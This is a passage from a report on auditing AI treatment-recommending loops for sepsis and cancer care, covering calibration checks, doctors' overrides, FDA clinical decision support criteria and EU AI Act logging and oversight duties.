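decisions. With $p$ at 20 percent, a rise to 35 percent takes 64 decisions, or about half a day in a unit that makes 120. A rise to 22 percent takes 3,600 decisions, or a month. Real delays would be longer because decisions about the same patient tend to resemble each other. The hospital also needs to fix the baseline before it switches the loop on. Since doctors move their own doses towards the advice they see, a baseline that the hospital keeps updating would drift along with the loop.

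The third measure compares predicted with observed outcomes, which can expose scores that are good only by luck. If the loop predicts a 15 percent risk of death for the treatments it selects and 20 percent of those patients die, the gap will usually be distinguishable from chance after about 260 patients. SepsisAgent's simulator also predicts blood pressure and lactate four hours ahead, so a hospital could check those forecasts at every decision without waiting to see which patients die.

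This comparison needs care once doctors act on the advice, because the advice then affects the outcomes and can make a harmful prediction come true. The doctors' overrides also distort it. Suppose the loop predicts a 20 percent risk for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. The other 100 have heart failure, which the simulator does not model, and half of them would die on the recommended dose. The doctors recognise these patients and treat them differently. Among the 900 whose orders they approve, 180 die, exactly as predicted, but only because the doctors have removed the cases that the model got wrong. A hospital might conclude from this match that the loop is accurate enough to act alone, but then 230 of 1,000 such patients would die instead of the predicted 200.

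Even a fair match between predictions and outcomes would cover only the treatments that patients received. A predicted risk of 30 percent can be correct for the chosen dose even if another dose would have lowered the risk to 22 percent.

No sepsis or cancer loop discussed so far has been reported to treat patients, so none has been audited this way in routine use. The closest example is the expert review of red alerts in Penda Health's trial in Nairobi, which compared the tool's advice with what clinicians did for real patients. But Penda's tool comments on a clinician's plan and doesn't search over scored treatments, so there was no search to examine.

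### The American test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets all four of the law's criteria. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Software that fails any criterion remains a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval to sell it.

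The fourth criterion is the most relevant to audit trails. The software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and point out missing or unexpected data for the particular patient. It also recommends putting the information most important to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

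The table applies the four criteria to a sepsis loop that recommends a dose to a doctor. The assessments are inferences from the guidance because the FDA has not ruled on this kind of system.

| Criterion | Would a sepsis loop meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors or tests | Doubtful. The FDA counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, and SepsisAgent follows such readings in four-hour steps. |
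| 2. Works from ordinary medical information | Yes for a single laboratory result, no for patterns |
| 3. Supports the clinician without directing a specific treatment | No if it gives one dose, possibly if it gives a ranked list |
| 4. Lets the clinician independently review the basis | Probably not, because sepsis decisions are often urgent |

According to the FDA's examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can fall outside device regulation, while software that analyses a patient's data to detect sepsis and raise an alarm is a device. A loop that picks one fluid dose for a patient in septic shock looks much closer to the sepsis alarm.

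Other loops are easier to classify. MeWM and CLARITY analyse scans, so they fail the first criterion. The guidance's first example of a device is software that uses a patient's scans to create a radiotherapy plan. TheraAgent, which writes treatment plans from case descriptions, has a better chance of avoiding regulation when the illness isn't urgent. The FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that a clinician reviews and finalises. A sepsis developer would struggle to use this exception because doctors choose widely different doses for the same patient.

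The third criterion may also push developers towards a design that works less well, because a ranked list of doses is easier to keep outside device regulation than a single dose. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, doctors did no better with several options than with no advice, but they may have done better with a single option.

### How much review is enough

The FDA's fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and a developer could satisfy much of it with good documentation. One example in the guidance fails because the developer did not adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the training data or the variables that drove the recommendation, even though the algorithm had learned from 100,000 cases. Adequate disclosure to doctors about R-LLMC would have to include the effective sample size of its main estimate of benefit, which is 1.9 patients.

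The experiments with explanations showed that disclosure does not guarantee that doctors catch bad advice. Under the guidance, some developers may need to test whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. At a public briefing in March, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show this. The guidance also does not recommend that developers disclose how many candidates the software tried, although a doctor needs that number to judge a winning score. Utah's draft law instead focuses on what the reviewer does with each output.

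Lawyers and officials differ most over urgent decisions. Under the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary, says that software supporting time-critical decisions remains a device. The officials at the March briefing were less strict. They said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that a recommendation about harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the criterion.

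The drafting has added to the confusion. The 2026 revision was supposed to consider urgency only under the fourth criterion and no longer under the third, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review noticed that some of the old wording remained under the third, possibly by oversight. The FDA deleted one such reference on 29 January, but several examples still give time-critical use as a reason why software fails "Criterion 3 or 4". Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), also sees no fundamental move towards deregulation in the revision, contrary to how the FDA's commissioner presented it.

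These disputes probably matter little for a sepsis loop, because it also has difficulty meeting the other criteria. They matter more for a loop that adjusts treatment over days. An official at the briefing said software using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it gives clinicians enough information to review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the device. A loop that recommends drug doses for critically ill patients would very probably qualify.

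Article 12 of the Act requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it and staying aware of automation bias. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the hospital to do the same with its own logs and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

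These duties are less specific than the audit trail described above. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, so a medical developer could argue that it needs to log only inputs, outputs and errors, not the rejected candidates. Six months is long enough to learn whether a sepsis patient survived for 90 days, but too short for a cancer loop that predicts survival over years. Other laws on medical records may require the hospital to keep the logs longer. Article 14 does not seem to require a doctor to approve each dose. A loop that adjusted a vasopressor by itself might comply if a competent person could monitor it and stop it in time.

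None of the four articles applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the new date covers AI embedded in medical devices.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Medical device law; a duty on developers and hospitals to support their staff's AI literacy |
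| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where medical device law already gives equivalent protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 August 2028 | Logging and oversight duties start to apply to high-risk AI in medical devices |

The literacy duty is weak because the amended text does not require anyone to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Even training may not be enough, since flawed suggestions misled the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI.

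The 2027 decision could change the duties before they apply. The Commission may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the rules on logging, human oversight and the developer's records. The hospital's duties under Article 26 are outside that range.

If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting any of them, unless it significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model in a loop would presumably count as a significant change. Retraining the simulator on another year of records is harder to classify, and without version numbers in the log nobody could tell when it happened.

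Europeans disagree about whether the rules are too demanding. The 2026 regulation describes the AI Act as complementing medical device law without duplicating it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and the recent changes more cosmetic than real, because they mainly give more time. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a conference on regulation called for a simpler framework and warned against relying too much on AI.

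Developers also lack technical standards for compliance. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published by the time of the update, and it covers quality management. Until a logging standard is published, a hospital that wants every candidate and score recorded will have to require this in its contract with the developer.
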